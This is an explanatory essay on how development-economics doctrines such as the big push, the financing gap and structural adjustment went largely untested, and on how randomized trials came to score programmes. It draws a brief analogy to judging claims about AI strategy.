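# Randomized evaluation in development economics and what it can teach about judging AI strategy

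## Which doctrines guided development policy before the trials?

Development economics asks why some countries are poor and what could make them richer. Governments and lenders have acted on its answers since the 1940s, and for about fifty years the most influential answers were very general: build many industries at once, fill the shortage of capital with aid, free the markets. In the late 1990s some economists began asking narrower questions. They assigned a single programme, such as free textbooks for schools, at random and then compared those who got it with those who didn't. These randomized trials changed how the field argues about evidence, but they could not settle every question, because nobody can randomly choose which countries industrialize. Advice about advanced AI faces some of the same difficulty.

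A *policy doctrine* is a general claim about which kind of policy works that people use to justify many separate decisions. The claim that poor countries stay poor for lack of capital is a doctrine when donors use it to justify a dam in one country and a budget grant in another. *Scoring* a doctrine means comparing what its supporters said would happen with what did happen, if possible by a rule set in advance. If a lender projects that its money will raise a country's growth to 5% a year, anyone can later score the projection against the actual growth rate.

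A good score does not prove that the policy worked, because the country might have grown at 5% anyway. The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the policy. Zambia grew poorer in the 1980s and 1990s while it took loan after loan from the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the two big public lenders to governments. Here the counterfactual is the income Zambians would have had without those loans, which nobody can observe. Using countries that did not borrow as a substitute invites *selection bias*, the error that arises when those who got a policy already differed from those who did not. Governments mostly sought these loans when their economies were already in trouble. In *What did structural adjustment adjust?*, Easterly (2004) compares the borrowers to hospital patients, who are sicker than people in the street although hospitals do not cause sickness.

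William Easterly, who worked at the World Bank before moving to New York University, still sees a use for simply checking whether institutions met their own stated targets. An institution held to those targets cannot blame a bad result on shocks nobody measured, or choose statistical controls that make its results look better.

### The big push

The *big push* is the doctrine that poor economies need many investments at once, because each is profitable only if the others go ahead too. *Problems of Industrialisation of Eastern and South-Eastern Europe* (Rosenstein-Rodan, 1943) set it out during the war, as part of a British study group's plans for reconstruction. Rosenstein-Rodan estimated that the region had 100 to 110 million people, of whom 20 to 25 million had little or no useful work on the land. He thought emigration on that scale was out of the question, so capital would have to come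 to the workers. He then had to explain why private investors would not bring enough of it.

His explanation starts with a shoe factory that hires 20,000 of these people off the land at much better pay. If they spent all their wages on shoes, the factory would have most of the market it needs, but they will spend most of the money on other things. If a million people went to work in a range of industries that together made most of what such workers buy, the workers in each industry would buy from the others, creating a market that no single factory could have had on its own.

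A made-up example shows how an economy can get stuck. A shoe factory and a shirt factory would each cost 100 a year to run, including the cost of capital, and 80 of that would be wages. Existing customers would buy 70 worth of shoes and 70 worth of shirts. The new workers, who had almost no money before, would spend a quarter of their wages on shoes, a quarter on shirts and the rest on food.

| | Sales to existing customers | Sales to its own workers | Sales to the other factory's workers | Costs | Profit or loss |
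|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One factory, alone | 70 | 20 | 0 | 100 | −10 |
| Each factory, if both open | 70 | 20 | 20 | 100 | +10 |

If two investors each expect the other not to build a factory, both are right not to build, though both would be right to build if each expected the other to. The economy can therefore end up with both factories or neither, and it can stay poor indefinitely without anybody making a mistake.

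The example works only because the factory wages raise the workers' incomes. If the workers had earned just as much on farms, neither factory would add to the other's sales, and building both would lose money, as building one does. Rosenstein-Rodan assumed a substantial rise in pay, reasoning that people who move to industrial towns need more food than before and have to pay for housing.

Nearly half a century later, Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny built a formal model of the idea in *Industrialization and the Big Push* (1989). They assumed imperfect competition, where firms have some control over their prices, and explored how industrializing together could be profitable for many sectors when none could break even alone. Such a model establishes that the argument is coherent, but it takes data to find out whether any actual country is stuck in this way.

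If each factory passes part of its benefit to others, one remedy is to put them all under one owner. Rosenstein-Rodan borrowed an illustration from the economist Allyn Young. A company studies a new Tube line, finds that fares would not repay the cost, and drops the project. A second company first buys the land and houses along the route, then builds the line and profits from the rise in property values. Rosenstein-Rodan wanted an "Eastern European Industrial Trust" to do the same for a region, planning all the new industry "like one huge firm or trust". The trust would also solve a problem with training. A private firm that trains a peasant as a skilled worker loses its investment when the worker leaves for a competitor, but the new industries as a whole keep the skill. The region was to supply at least half the capital, and creditor countries were to take half the shares.

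Several claims in this plan could be checked. Rosenstein-Rodan thought foreign capital would make industrialization much faster than self-sufficiency on the Russian model, and spoke of finding profitable work for half the surplus workers within ten years of the war, instead of perhaps a fifth. He also suggested that the push could be temporary, because ordinary private incentives might take over once the industries existed. A later prediction was harder to test. *Notes on the Theory of the "Big Push"* (Rosenstein-Rodan, 1957) opens with the proposition that a development programme needs some minimum of resources to have any chance of success. If so, aid should achieve little until it passes that threshold, and then a great deal. But unless somebody names the threshold beforehand, a supporter can explain any disappointing result by saying that the push was too small.

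### The financing gap

According to Easterly (2005), in *Reliving the '50s*, the story of a poverty trap, a big push and a takeoff was the original justification for foreign aid. It did not by itself tell a donor how much to give. By 1961 Rosenstein-Rodan (1961), in *International Aid for Underdeveloped Countries*, was setting out a method for computing how much foreign capital poor countries required, and the aid agencies came to rely on a short piece of arithmetic known as the financing gap:

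required investment (% of GDP) = target growth (% a year) × capital-output ratio

financing gap = required investment − domestic saving and private finance

The capital-output ratio here is the amount of investment needed for one extra unit of yearly output. A country with a GDP of 100 units that wants to grow by 5% needs 5 more units of output next year. At a ratio of 4, that takes 20 units of investment, or 20% of GDP. If its people save 12% of GDP and no private money comes in from abroad, the gap is 8% of GDP. For an economy of $10 billion, that means $800 million of aid a year.

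*The Ghost of Financing Gap* (Easterly 1999) traces the formula to a 1946 article by Evsey Domar about recessions and investment in the United States. The article did not discuss poor countries, and Domar later disavowed the use of the model for them, as Jakiela (2026) tells her students in *The Big Push*. Hollis Chenery and Alan Strout nonetheless gave the aid version its standard form in 1966. Chenery later became chief economic adviser to the World Bank's president, and in 1971 Bank economists put the model on a computer, with a one-year lag between investment and growth.

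Easterly found that over 90% of the Bank's country economists still used some variant of it in the 1990s. He had been on a team that extended the software. The economists picked a growth target, assumed a ratio and a saving rate, and took the result to the meetings where donors agreed on a country's aid. Donors also applied their own judgement, but the number influenced what they gave. In 1995 the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development published the same calculation as the one above, which showed that growth of 5% would need investment of at least 20% of GDP. Its chief economist later told Easterly that the bank did not lend on that basis.

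The arithmetic fits poorly with the big push theory it was used to support. In the worked example, a country with no aid invests 12% of GDP and grows by 3%. With half the gap filled, it invests 16% and grows by 4%. Each dollar of aid adds the same amount of growth, so there is no threshold and no trap, and half the aid produces half the extra growth. In Rosenstein-Rodan's theory, a half-sized push might achieve nothing. A donor could use the big push to argue that aid was urgent and the formula to calculate the amount, without noticing that the two imply different results for a smaller sum.

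The formula is so simple that it is easy to check. Easterly derives two predictions from it: each extra dollar of aid should add a dollar of investment, and growth should rise in fixed proportion to investment in the short run. Some defenders fell back on the weaker claim that investment was necessary for growth but not sufficient. This can also be tested, because it implies that countries should hardly ever grow fast without first investing as much as the formula requires. Easterly knew of no full test across countries before his own.

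### Structural adjustment and the Washington Consensus

The oil shocks of the 1970s left many poor countries unable to pay for their imports. The World Bank concluded that its lending for individual projects had paid too little attention to a country's wider policies, and that emergency loans would have to require changes in them. On 5 February 1980 its president, Robert McNamara, won the board's approval for a new kind of loan. *Structural adjustment* is lending by the World Bank and the IMF, from 1980, on condition that the borrower make market-oriented reforms.

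Turkey got the first structural adjustment loan, $200 million, on 25 March 1980. The World Bank's *First Structural Adjustment Loan approved* gives its aims as lower inflation, more foreign exchange earnings and more resources raised at home. The Bank's *Loan Agreement* (1980) describes the reforms as measures the Turkish government had itself listed in a letter to the Bank that February. A loan to Côte d'Ivoire the following year called for broader changes to how the economy worked. According to Easterly, the government was to raise public saving, let world market conditions guide production, reorganize state enterprises and reward exporters. The IMF's loans put more weight on cutting budget deficits and inflation, and on devaluing the currency.

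McNamara proposed that the Bank support each borrower for three to five years, during which the country's external deficit would shrink to a manageable size while growth continued. These predictions could be checked country by country. In 1983 the Bank's *World Development Report* also gave a central projection of 3.3% growth per person a year in developing countries from 1982 to 1995. That figure covered countries with and without loans, so it is a better test of the Bank's general outlook than of adjustment lending.

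The best-known label for the reforms is the Washington Consensus, the name the economist John Williamson gave in 1989 to a list of ten that he thought official Washington could agree on for Latin America. In *What Should the World Bank Think about the Washington Consensus?*, Williamson (2000) reviews the ten points and explains how he thought each could help, particularly the poor.

| Reform | What Williamson expected of it |
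|---|---|
| Fiscal discipline | Less inflation, which is bad for income distribution |
| Public spending moved to primary health, primary education and infrastructure | High economic returns and better health and schooling for the poor |
| Tax reform: lower marginal rates, broader base | No harm to income distribution, and possibly an improvement |
| Interest rate liberalization | A flawed point as first written, because without financial supervision it can end in a banking crisis |
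| Competitive exchange rate | Growth led by exports and free of crises |
| Trade liberalization | More demand for unskilled labour, especially in low-income countries |
| Openness to foreign direct investment | Growth and the spread of technology, if import protection is not excessive |
| Privatization | Efficiency and healthier public finances, if bidding is competitive |
| Deregulation of entry and exit | Fewer barriers that protect privileged elites |
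| Secure property rights | Protection for people who cannot defend what they own, such as squatters around Lima |

Some of these are plain predictions. If a poor country opens to trade, demand for its unskilled workers should rise, and economists can check this by looking at wages and employment. Others depend on conditions, which matter when scoring them. When a privatization enriches a few insiders, as Williamson says happened in Russia, a supporter can reply that it was the wrong sort of privatization. That may be correct, but it would be more convincing if the supporter had said beforehand which sort was right.

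By the late 1990s many writers used "Washington Consensus" to mean market-oriented reform in general, or the belief that markets can handle everything. This annoyed Williamson, who held no such belief. During the 1990s the main economic institutions in Washington urged countries to let capital move freely across their borders. Williamson had left full freedom of capital movements off his list, and he regarded such freedom as the main reason the East Asian financial crisis spread beyond Thailand. The crisis therefore counts heavily against the Consensus if the term means what Washington recommended in the 1990s, but hardly at all if it means Williamson's ten points of 1989.

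### Claims about AI strategy

An *AI strategy claim* is a claim about which actions by governments, companies or funders make the long-run outcome of advanced AI better or worse. One example is that slowing frontier training (the training of the most capable models) lowers catastrophic risk. Another is that a safety-minded company does more good by building such models than by staying out of the race. Like the big push, either claim can justify many separate decisions, such as passing a law, delaying a product or choosing an employer.

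Development economics is a useful comparison because both fields advise on large, expensive choices, and nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. If a government slows the training of AI models and no catastrophe follows, its citizens will not learn what would have happened at full speed, just as Zambians cannot find out how they would have fared without the loans. Development economists could at least check national accounts every year, but AI strategists have no such annual figure for claims about the long run. They have to find evidence available sooner that could show those claims to be wrong.

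## Why did the doctrines go untested while they were in force?

While the doctrines were in force, lenders and aid agencies mostly recorded their own activity. According to an article in Boston Review, for a long time they judged performance mainly by the number of projects launched and the amount of money spent. Adjustment lenders also checked whether governments had done what they promised, such as devaluing the currency or cutting a subsidy. They usually paid out a loan in instalments and released the next one when they judged that the government had done enough. They also compared the country's economy before and after the loan.

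None of these measures shows what would have happened without the loan. The amount disbursed measures only the lender's activity. A record of conditions met shows that a government carried out the reforms, but it doesn't test the doctrine that those reforms would bring growth. A before-and-after comparison does measure the economy, but it mixes the loan's effect with the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime. Suppose the price of a country's main export collapses and its economy shrinks by 2%. The government takes an adjustment loan, and the next year the economy grows by 2%. The loan seems to have added four percentage points to growth. But if export prices recovered and the economy would have grown by 3% without the loan, the loan reduced growth by one percentage point.

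Single programmes had the same problem. *When Will We Ever Learn?* (Savedoff, Levine and Birdsall, 2006) gives the example of teacher training, where managers would know how much they spent, how many courses they held and how many teachers attended. To find out whether pupils learned more as a result, somebody has to collect data on a comparison group, preferably with a plan made before the programme starts. Few people did. Of the 127 studies of community health financing in one review, two reached solid conclusions about access to health care.

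Sometimes the way officials chose sites ruled out a fair comparison. India's District Primary Education Program was the largest education programme the World Bank sponsored, and its backers meant it as a showcase. Duflo and Kremer (2003) report that officials picked the first districts partly for their "ability to show success in a reasonable time frame", which creates selection bias in the programme's favour.

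### Testing the financing gap

The standard version of the financing-gap formula was 33 years old when Easterly published his test of its two predictions in 1999. He fitted two lines to each country's yearly figures, one relating investment to aid and the other relating growth to the previous year's investment.

| Link | Data | What a country had to show | Countries that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
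| Aid to investment | 88 countries, 1965–95 | At least one extra dollar of investment per dollar of aid, statistically significant | 6 |
| Investment to growth | 138 countries, 1950–92 | Growth significantly proportional to investment, with a capital-output ratio between 2 and 5 | 4 |

Two of the six countries that passed the aid test, Hong Kong and China, received almost no aid. In 36 of the 88 countries, more aid went with significantly less investment. This doesn't mean that aid reduced investment, since a drought could have both lowered investment and brought in aid. Easterly tested only whether the two moved together as users of the formula expected. The four countries that passed the growth test were Israel, Liberia, Réunion and Tunisia. Only Tunisia passed both tests, and with so many countries a single success could easily be luck.

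He also tested the defenders' weaker claim, that investment was necessary for growth. At a capital-output ratio of 3.5, growth of 7% requires investment of 24.5% of GDP, and faster growth requires more. But when a country grew by 7% or more in a year, it had invested the required amount the year before in only 9% of cases. At a ratio of 2, the most lenient he tried, the share was only 37%. These tests cover the short run, as did the institutions' use of the formula. Other research had generally found that investment and growth are correlated over longer periods.

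Easterly then calculated how rich each aid recipient would have become if the formula had been right. Zambia would have been an industrialized country, and Chad, Jamaica and Mozambique would also have been top performers. The formula did not predict the successes of Singapore and Thailand. Across all the recipients, predicted and actual growth were slightly negatively correlated.

Meanwhile the institutions kept using the formula. In 1996 World Bank economists applied it to Uganda and warned donors that giving less aid could harm growth over the next few years. The IMF was training officials from developing countries to do the same calculation. The habit was so strong that the Bank's 1996 report on Russia included a disclaimer that its projections were not an estimate of investment requirements.

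Easterly offered some guesses about why the formula survived. It gave agencies an easy way to justify an amount of aid, and nobody got into trouble for using it when everybody else did. An economist writing one country report would have had to do all the work of building a better model, though the benefit would have gone mostly to others. Academics had little reason to test the formula because they had already dropped the model by the time they had large cross-country datasets, and the profession seldom rewards people for testing models it has abandoned.

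*Foreign Aid, Conditionality and Ghost of the Financing Gap*, a reply to Easterly, defends the lenders by arguing that they used such calculations flexibly, as a basis for discussion with donors and governments. That may be so, but it doesn't make the predictions more accurate. The predictions also become harder to score if economists adjust the numbers in negotiation and nobody records the original forecast. Outdated calculations can stay in use for a long time this way. Clemens and Moss (2005), in *Ghost of 0.7%*, traced the target for rich countries to give 0.7% of national income in aid to a calculation from the early 1960s, based on a model that economists no longer found credible.

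### Cross-country growth regressions

To judge broader claims, such as the claim that free trade makes countries richer, economists turned to cross-country growth regressions. A researcher collects the growth rates and policies of perhaps a hundred countries and estimates an equation like this one:

growth = a + b × policy + c × initial income + other controls + error

If the policy variable is openness to trade, *b* is the difference in growth between otherwise similar countries that differ by one unit of openness. Interpreting *b* as the effect of openness requires assuming that the controls capture every other relevant difference and that growth does not affect openness.

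Theory gave economists reason to expect large effects of policy on growth. Easterly (2003), in *National Policies and Economic Growth*, describes a simple model in which a 30% tax on investment lowers growth by 3.5 percentage points a year. After thirty years, the country would be 65% poorer than without the tax. An effect that large should be hard to miss, and early regressions did seem to find large effects. In 2001 the World Bank researchers Paul Collier and David Dollar used an unpublished regression by Easterly to conclude that policy reform could cut world poverty rates in half. When Easterly re-examined the evidence, the link between policy and growth depended on the countries with the most extreme policies, and it changed with the method of estimation. Very high inflation may still be ruinous, but these results give a government with moderate inflation little reason to expect a boom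 from lowering it further.

The best-known regression on aid is in Craig Burnside and David Dollar's *Aid, Policies, and Growth* (2000). It included a term for aid multiplied by an index of policy, which combined the budget balance, inflation and openness to trade. A positive coefficient on this term means that aid does more for growth where policy is better. Burnside and Dollar found one in data for 1970 to 1993, and concluded that aid raised growth in countries with good policies but did little elsewhere. This result was convenient for donors, who could use it to decide where to send money and to explain why so much earlier aid had disappointed.

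In a 2004 comment, William Easterly, Ross Levine and David Roodman extended the data to 1997, filled in missing observations and ran the same regression. The coefficient was no longer distinguishable from zero. They did not conclude that aid fails, in well-run countries or elsewhere. But a result that disappears when four more years and some missing observations are added is a poor basis for deciding which countries get aid.

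The trade results fared no better. In 1995 Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner classified countries as open or closed by five criteria and found that the open ones grew much faster. Francisco Rodríguez and Dani Rodrik examined the criteria separately in *Trade Policy and Economic Growth* (2001) and found that tariffs and other direct barriers to imports contributed little to the result. Most of it came from two other criteria: a large gap between the official and black-market exchange rates, and a state monopoly on major exports. The first is often a symptom of general economic mismanagement, and the second mostly picked out African countries, which grew slowly for many reasons. The original study was therefore weak evidence that cutting tariffs would raise growth.

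*In Search of Reforms for Growth* (Easterly, 2019) recounts how Rodríguez and Rodrik overturned four prominent trade studies in all, using new data or plausible changes to the equations. Easterly adds that the regressions never resolved the question of causality and that most did not measure policy. Inflation, for example, is an outcome that a government influences but does not set. Some later studies using other methods have again found gains from opening to trade, so the reversals did not prove that trade policy is unimportant. Economists had data on about a hundred countries and dozens of reasonable control variables to choose from, so capable economists could reach opposite conclusions, and a supporter of almost any doctrine could find a regression to cite.

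### Did advocates prefer not to know?

The explanations so far, weak methods and late data, are fairly innocent. Pritchett (2002), in *It pays to be ignorant*, proposed a less innocent one. People who promote a programme may lose support if they learn how well it works, so they have a reason not to find out. The blog post *This is the fourth summary and commentary on the essays* (2009) describes the model as it appeared in a later book, where Pritchett drew on a dozen years at the World Bank.

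The main character is an advocate who believes in a programme and wants to get it as much money as possible. She needs support from three groups. Her core supporters are easily satisfied because they are altruistic or have a stake in the programme, such as a contract to deliver it. The general public pays for the programme and wants to see a reasonable benefit. Hard-headed economists accept only randomized trials as evidence.

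The advocate has enough money to start with either a rigorous trial or a pilot project that she then promotes. Her choice depends on how effective she thinks the programme is and how altruistic the public is. If she expects a large measured effect, as with vaccination, a trial makes sense because it can win over the economists too. If she expects a modest effect, she does better to promote a pilot, because a trial may show that the effect is smaller than the public demands. A less altruistic public demands a larger effect, so advocates have reason to test fewer programmes.

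She needn't be a cynic to decide against a trial. In an invented example, promotion would bring in $10 million, while a trial would bring in $16 million if the result is good and $2 million if it is bad. If she thinks a good result has a 50% chance, the trial brings in $9 million on average, so she won't run it. She would need to be at least 57% confident of a good result. An advocate who honestly thinks her programme is as likely to work as not will therefore avoid testing it, although the result would be very useful to everyone else.

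An advocate of a good programme could gain by publicizing a rival programme's bad results, but the rival's advocates could retaliate. In Pritchett's account, advocates therefore tend to keep quiet about one another's failures and agree on the message that aid is good and the world needs more of it.

A model of this kind shows that an incentive exists, but not that it kept anyone from running a trial. Boleslavsky, Carlin and Cotton (2019), in *Disincentive Effects of Evaluation*, reach the related conclusion that people who design projects prefer less rigorous evaluation than their funders would, but they too rely on a theoretical model. History offers a partial test of whether economists simply lacked a method. De Souza Leão and Eyal (2019), in *The rise of randomized controlled trials (RCTs) in international development*, found that researchers ran a wave of trials in developing countries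 from the 1960s to the early 1980s, on family planning, public health and education. Lack of a method is therefore a poor excuse for not testing programmes of this sort, but a much better one for structural adjustment or the big push, where no trial was possible and the regressions were unreliable.

De Souza Leão and Eyal attribute the end of that first wave to politics, though not quite the kind Pritchett describes. Participants, officials and politicians objected to leaving people out of a programme by lottery, and the government agencies that paid for the trials were exposed to their complaints. Later, Mexico's cash-transfer programme PROGRESA did well in a randomized trial, so its backers had little to fear from the evidence. Yet Duflo and Kremer report that the urban version was not going to start with a trial, because of strong opposition to making some people wait. Duflo and Kremer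 also had little trouble finding charities willing to take part in trials if somebody else paid. Those charities may have been unusually confident, but their willingness suggests that money was often the obstacle.

### The evaluation gap

*When Will We Ever Learn?* identifies lack of money as a central reason for the shortage of evaluations. A working group at the Center for Global Development, a Washington research institute, produced the report after 18 months of consultation. Savedoff and colleagues treat knowledge about what works as partly a public good, meaning that anyone can use it, no matter who paid. If Kenya pays for a study of school meals, Uganda can read it for free. Each government or agency counts only its own benefit and is tempted to wait for others to pay, so together they fund too few studies. Timing makes this worse, because officials have to set up an evaluation while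 they are busy launching the programme, and the results may come only after they have moved on.

The group proposed a "council" of governments, agencies and charities that would choose shared questions, set quality standards and give grants for designing studies. The group's members could not agree on whether the council should also run a common fund for the evaluations themselves. Some feared that a fund would take money from existing work, while others thought the council would leave the main problem unsolved without one.

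The proposal led to the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, or 3ie, which began work in 2008 and funds evaluations. Ruth Levine, who had co-chaired the working group, hoped that 3ie's independence and broad membership would speed up learning about what works. Shared funding directly addresses the public-good problem. It does less about the problem Pritchett raised, since an advocate who fears the answer can still refuse to let evaluators in, even if the study is free. Because the working group had considered only social programmes such as health and schooling, its proposals would not have led to tests of a doctrine like structural adjustment.

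## How does a randomized trial score a programme, and why did economists adopt it?

Economists describe what a randomized trial measures in terms of *potential outcomes*. Before a school hands out textbooks, each pupil has two possible test scores, Y(1) with a book and Y(0) without one. The book's effect on that pupil is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe this effect, because a pupil either gets a book or doesn't, and the other score is counterfactual.

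Researchers therefore try to estimate the *average treatment effect* (ATE), which is the mean of these differences over all the pupils:

ATE = E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

Here E stands for the average. The obvious estimate is the mean score of pupils with books minus the mean score of pupils without. That difference has two parts:

difference in means = average effect on pupils with books + (their average Y(0) − the other pupils' average Y(0))

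The part in brackets is the selection bias. An invented class of four pupils shows how large it can be.

| Pupil | Score without a book | Score with a book | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 42 | 2 |
| B | 50 | 54 | 4 |
| C | 60 | 66 | 6 |
| D | 70 | 78 | 8 |

The average effect is 5 points. If the parents of C and D buy the books, C and D average 72 and the other two average 45, a difference of 27 points. Only 7 of those points come from the books, because C and D would have led by 20 without them.

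Now suppose the teacher draws two names from a hat instead. The six possible pairs are equally likely, and they would give differences in means of −17, −6, 5, 5, 16 and 27. These average 5, which is the true effect. Statisticians call such an estimate *unbiased* because its errors cancel out over many draws. The teacher doesn't need to know which pupils are strong or what their families are like for this to work.

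But the teacher gets only one draw, and it could make textbooks appear to lower scores by 17 points. Advocates of trials sometimes skip over this. Banerjee, Duflo and Kremer (2016), in *The Influence of Randomized Controlled Trials on Development Economics Research*, write that under random assignment "any difference between treatment and control units reflects the impact" of the programme. Ravallion (2020), in *Should the Randomistas (Continue to) Rule?*, objects that even a perfect trial contains some error from chance. ("Randomistas" is a common nickname for the method's advocates.) His example is a Danish study that randomly split 860 elderly people into two groups and treated neither. After 18 months the death rates differed by an amount that chance produces only about 3 times in 1,000. With thousands of trials in print, a few are bound to contain chance differences this rare.

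People don't always use what a lottery offers them. If researchers offer loans at random, they can measure the effect of the offer, known as the intent-to-treat effect, by comparing everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't. Comparing only the borrowers with the control group would bring back selection bias, because people choose whether to borrow. Researchers can instead calculate the effect of the loans from the effect of the offer. If the offer raised average income by 10 and half the people offered a loan accepted, the loans raised borrowers' income by 20 on average, provided that the offer did nothing for those who refused and that nobody in the control group got a loan elsewhere.

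### How large does a trial have to be?

With more people, an unlucky draw does less damage. Suppose a trial has 200 people in each arm, meaning 200 with the programme and 200 without, and the outcome has a standard deviation of 1. The standard error, roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the true effect, is

standard error = √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.1

By convention, researchers count an effect as detected if the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens only 5% of the time when there is no effect. If the true effect were 0.196, about half of all such trials would miss it. *Statistical power* is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if it exists. For a power of 80%, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors from zero:

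smallest detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.1 = 0.28

On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, the smallest effect this trial can reliably detect is about 4 points. If the programme raises scores by 2 points, the trial will miss the effect about three times in four, and a careless reader will conclude that the programme doesn't work. Halving the smallest detectable effect takes four times as many people.

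Often researchers can't randomize individuals. Classmates share textbooks, and officials may be unwilling to pay one family and not its neighbours. Researchers then randomize whole schools or villages, but people in one village have the same teachers and the same weather, so their outcomes resemble one another and each extra villager adds less information. The intra-group correlation measures this resemblance, from 0 for none to 1 if everyone in a group has the same outcome. With groups of 20 and a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of

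1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9

The standard error grows by a factor of about 1.7, the square root of 2.9, so the smallest detectable effect rises from 0.28 to about 0.48. The 200 people in each arm provide as much information as 69 unrelated people would.

| Each arm contains | People per arm | Standard error | Smallest effect detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 separate individuals | 200 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
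| 10 groups of 20 | 200 | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| 10 groups of 40 | 400 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| 20 groups of 20 | 400 | 0.12 | 0.34 |

Doubling the number of groups makes a trial's estimate much more precise, whereas adding the same number of people to existing groups hardly helps. A trial with thousands of pupils in a handful of schools can therefore be much less precise than it looks.

### Fixing the rules in advance

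A large trial can still mislead if the researchers decide what to count after they have seen the data. Suppose a programme has no effect on anything, and they test 20 unrelated outcomes. The chance that at least one of them looks statistically significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If they report only that one, the programme will seem to have worked.

Economists took two remedies from medicine. To register a trial, researchers enter it in a public database, ideally before it begins, with its main outcomes and planned size. The American Economic Association opened a registry in 2013. If the results are disappointing and no paper appears, others can still find out that the trial took place. In a *pre-analysis plan*, which is more detailed, researchers commit to a main outcome, an equation, the subgroups they will examine and a way of correcting for the number of tests.

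In *Reshaping Institutions*, Casey, Glennerster and Miguel (2012) showed how much a pre-analysis plan can affect a trial's conclusions. They followed their plan for a trial of a village development programme in Sierra Leone and found no lasting change in how villages made decisions. When they then picked outcomes selectively, they found they could have reported that the programme either strengthened or weakened local institutions.

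A pre-analysis plan also makes a bad result harder to explain away than it was for supporters of the big push, because the researchers have named the outcome and the test beforehand. But some good ideas come only after a surprise. In the first Kenyan textbook trial, the researchers thought to look separately at stronger and weaker pupils because the average result had puzzled them. The usual compromise is to report such analyses but label them exploratory. Plans also do little good if nobody compares them with the finished paper.

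### From Kenya and Mexico to a Nobel prize

The Kenyan school trials started more or less by accident. In his Nobel lecture, *Experimentation, Innovation, and Economics*, Kremer (2019) recalls that he had taught secondary school in Kenya before he became an economist. He went back in 1994 to visit friends, one of whom had just joined an education charity that wanted to know what its work achieved. The charity already had to choose which schools to help first, and Kremer suggested choosing them at random.

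Researchers had run trials in poor countries before these. Ravallion counts 133 published between 1981 and 1999, the earliest from a World Bank project that tested textbooks and radio mathematics lessons in Nicaragua. According to Kremer, the main change after 1994 was speed. Researchers in the 1970s had typically evaluated one large government programme at a time. Later researchers could work with charities, which don't have to serve a whole country at once, and research grants often paid for the programme as well as the study. They could therefore alter a design and test it again without waiting for a government to pay for the next round. They also asked narrower questions. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2019) says Kremer split the question of how to improve education and skills into smaller ones that a field experiment could answer.

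In Mexico, the government ran the experiment. The economy had shrunk more in 1995 than in any year for half a century, and the government's 15 food subsidy programmes did little for the very poor. Lustig (2011), in *Scholars Who Became Practitioners*, reports that the poorest fifth of the population got 8.5% of the milk subsidy and 17.3% of the tortilla subsidy. Santiago Levy, an economist at the finance ministry, and José Gómez de León, a demographer, designed a replacement, PROGRESA, which paid mothers cash if their children attended school and the family went to health check-ups.

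PROGRESA began in August 1997 in small rural communities. In its trial, 320 of 506 villages, chosen at random, started receiving payments in 1998, and the other 186 served as controls until 2000 (Behrman 2007, *Policy-Oriented Research Impact Assessment (PORIA) Case Study*). The sample had more than 24,000 households, or about 47 per village. With an intra-group correlation of 0.1, a trial of this size can detect effects as small as about 0.09 standard deviations, much smaller than most trials can.

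The government hired the International Food Policy Research Institute in Washington to analyse the results. World Bank economists had been keen to take part, but a Mexican official told them that people would see the Bank as promoting an agenda. Mexico was in a financial crisis, and structural adjustment was a sensitive subject. Behrman's interviewees also remembered strong pressure to start payments before anyone had collected baseline data, and to enrol the control villages early. They credited the outside evaluators with helping the programme's staff resist it.

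Gómez de León wanted a rigorous evaluation partly to protect the programme from politicians. Mexican anti-poverty programmes tended to end when the president who started them left office, even if the next president came from the same party. In 2000 the ruling party lost the presidency for the first time in about seventy years. Between the July election and the December handover, outgoing officials showed the trial's results to the president-elect, Vicente Fox, and his team. Fox kept the programme, renamed it Oportunidades and, as Lustig reports, expanded it from 2.3 million households to 4.2 million. The programme also survived the next change of president, in 2006.

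The trial probably helped the programme survive, since Fox's team had little reason to trust their predecessors' word alone, but we can't observe what would have happened without it. Of the 33 people who answered Behrman's question about the evaluation, 25 said it had played an important part in the programme's survival. Many of them, though, had worked on the programme or the evaluation. Behrman had been a consultant on the evaluation, and Lustig had helped to arrange it. Good results were not enough to save a similar programme in Bangladesh, which gave families food for sending their children to school. The institute that evaluated the Mexican programme had also evaluated this one and found that it apparently raised enrolment, but cash transfers replaced it in 2003, after a change of government.

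Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and Sendhil Mullainathan founded the Poverty Action Lab, now called J-PAL, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2003. It began with four affiliated professors and 33 projects, according to de Souza Leão and Eyal. J-PAL's *Introduction to randomized evaluations* now reports more than 1,100 trials in over 90 countries. A sister organization, Innovations for Poverty Action, opened in 2002, and the World Bank set up its own evaluation unit in 2005.

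The wider literature grew just as fast. Ravallion finds that 333 trials were published in 2015 and that the number grew by about 20% a year, more than twice the rate for scientific publishing as a whole. Banerjee and colleagues found that five leading economics journals published no trials from developing countries in 2000 and ten in 2015, out of 32 papers on development. In 2019 Banerjee, Duflo and Kremer shared the Nobel prize in economics for their experimental approach to reducing poverty. Even so, Ravallion cites a count in which trials made up only about 10% of the development papers in 14 journals.

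### Why did trials catch on?

The simplest explanation for why economists adopted randomized trials is that trials give better answers. Ravallion recalls that by the mid-1990s, seminar audiences regularly found reasons to doubt how economists inferred causes from non-experimental data. Random assignment let researchers avoid most of these disputes. But Banerjee and Duflo, in *The Experimental Approach to Economics*, see the main advantage in the close collaboration between researchers and the people who run programmes, which lets researchers create variation they would rarely find in existing data. For example, researchers have randomized the wages offered to new government employees and the incentives of tax collectors in Pakistan.

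Ravallion accepts that trials can remove bias but denies that this always makes them more accurate. The usual measure of accuracy is mean squared error, the squared bias plus the variance. In his example, an unbiased trial has a variance of 2. An observational study with the same budget has twice the sample, and so a variance of 1, but it has a bias of −0.5. The mean squared error is 2 for the trial and 1.25 for the observational study. The trial's estimate falls within 0.5 of the truth 27% of the time, compared with 34% for the observational study.

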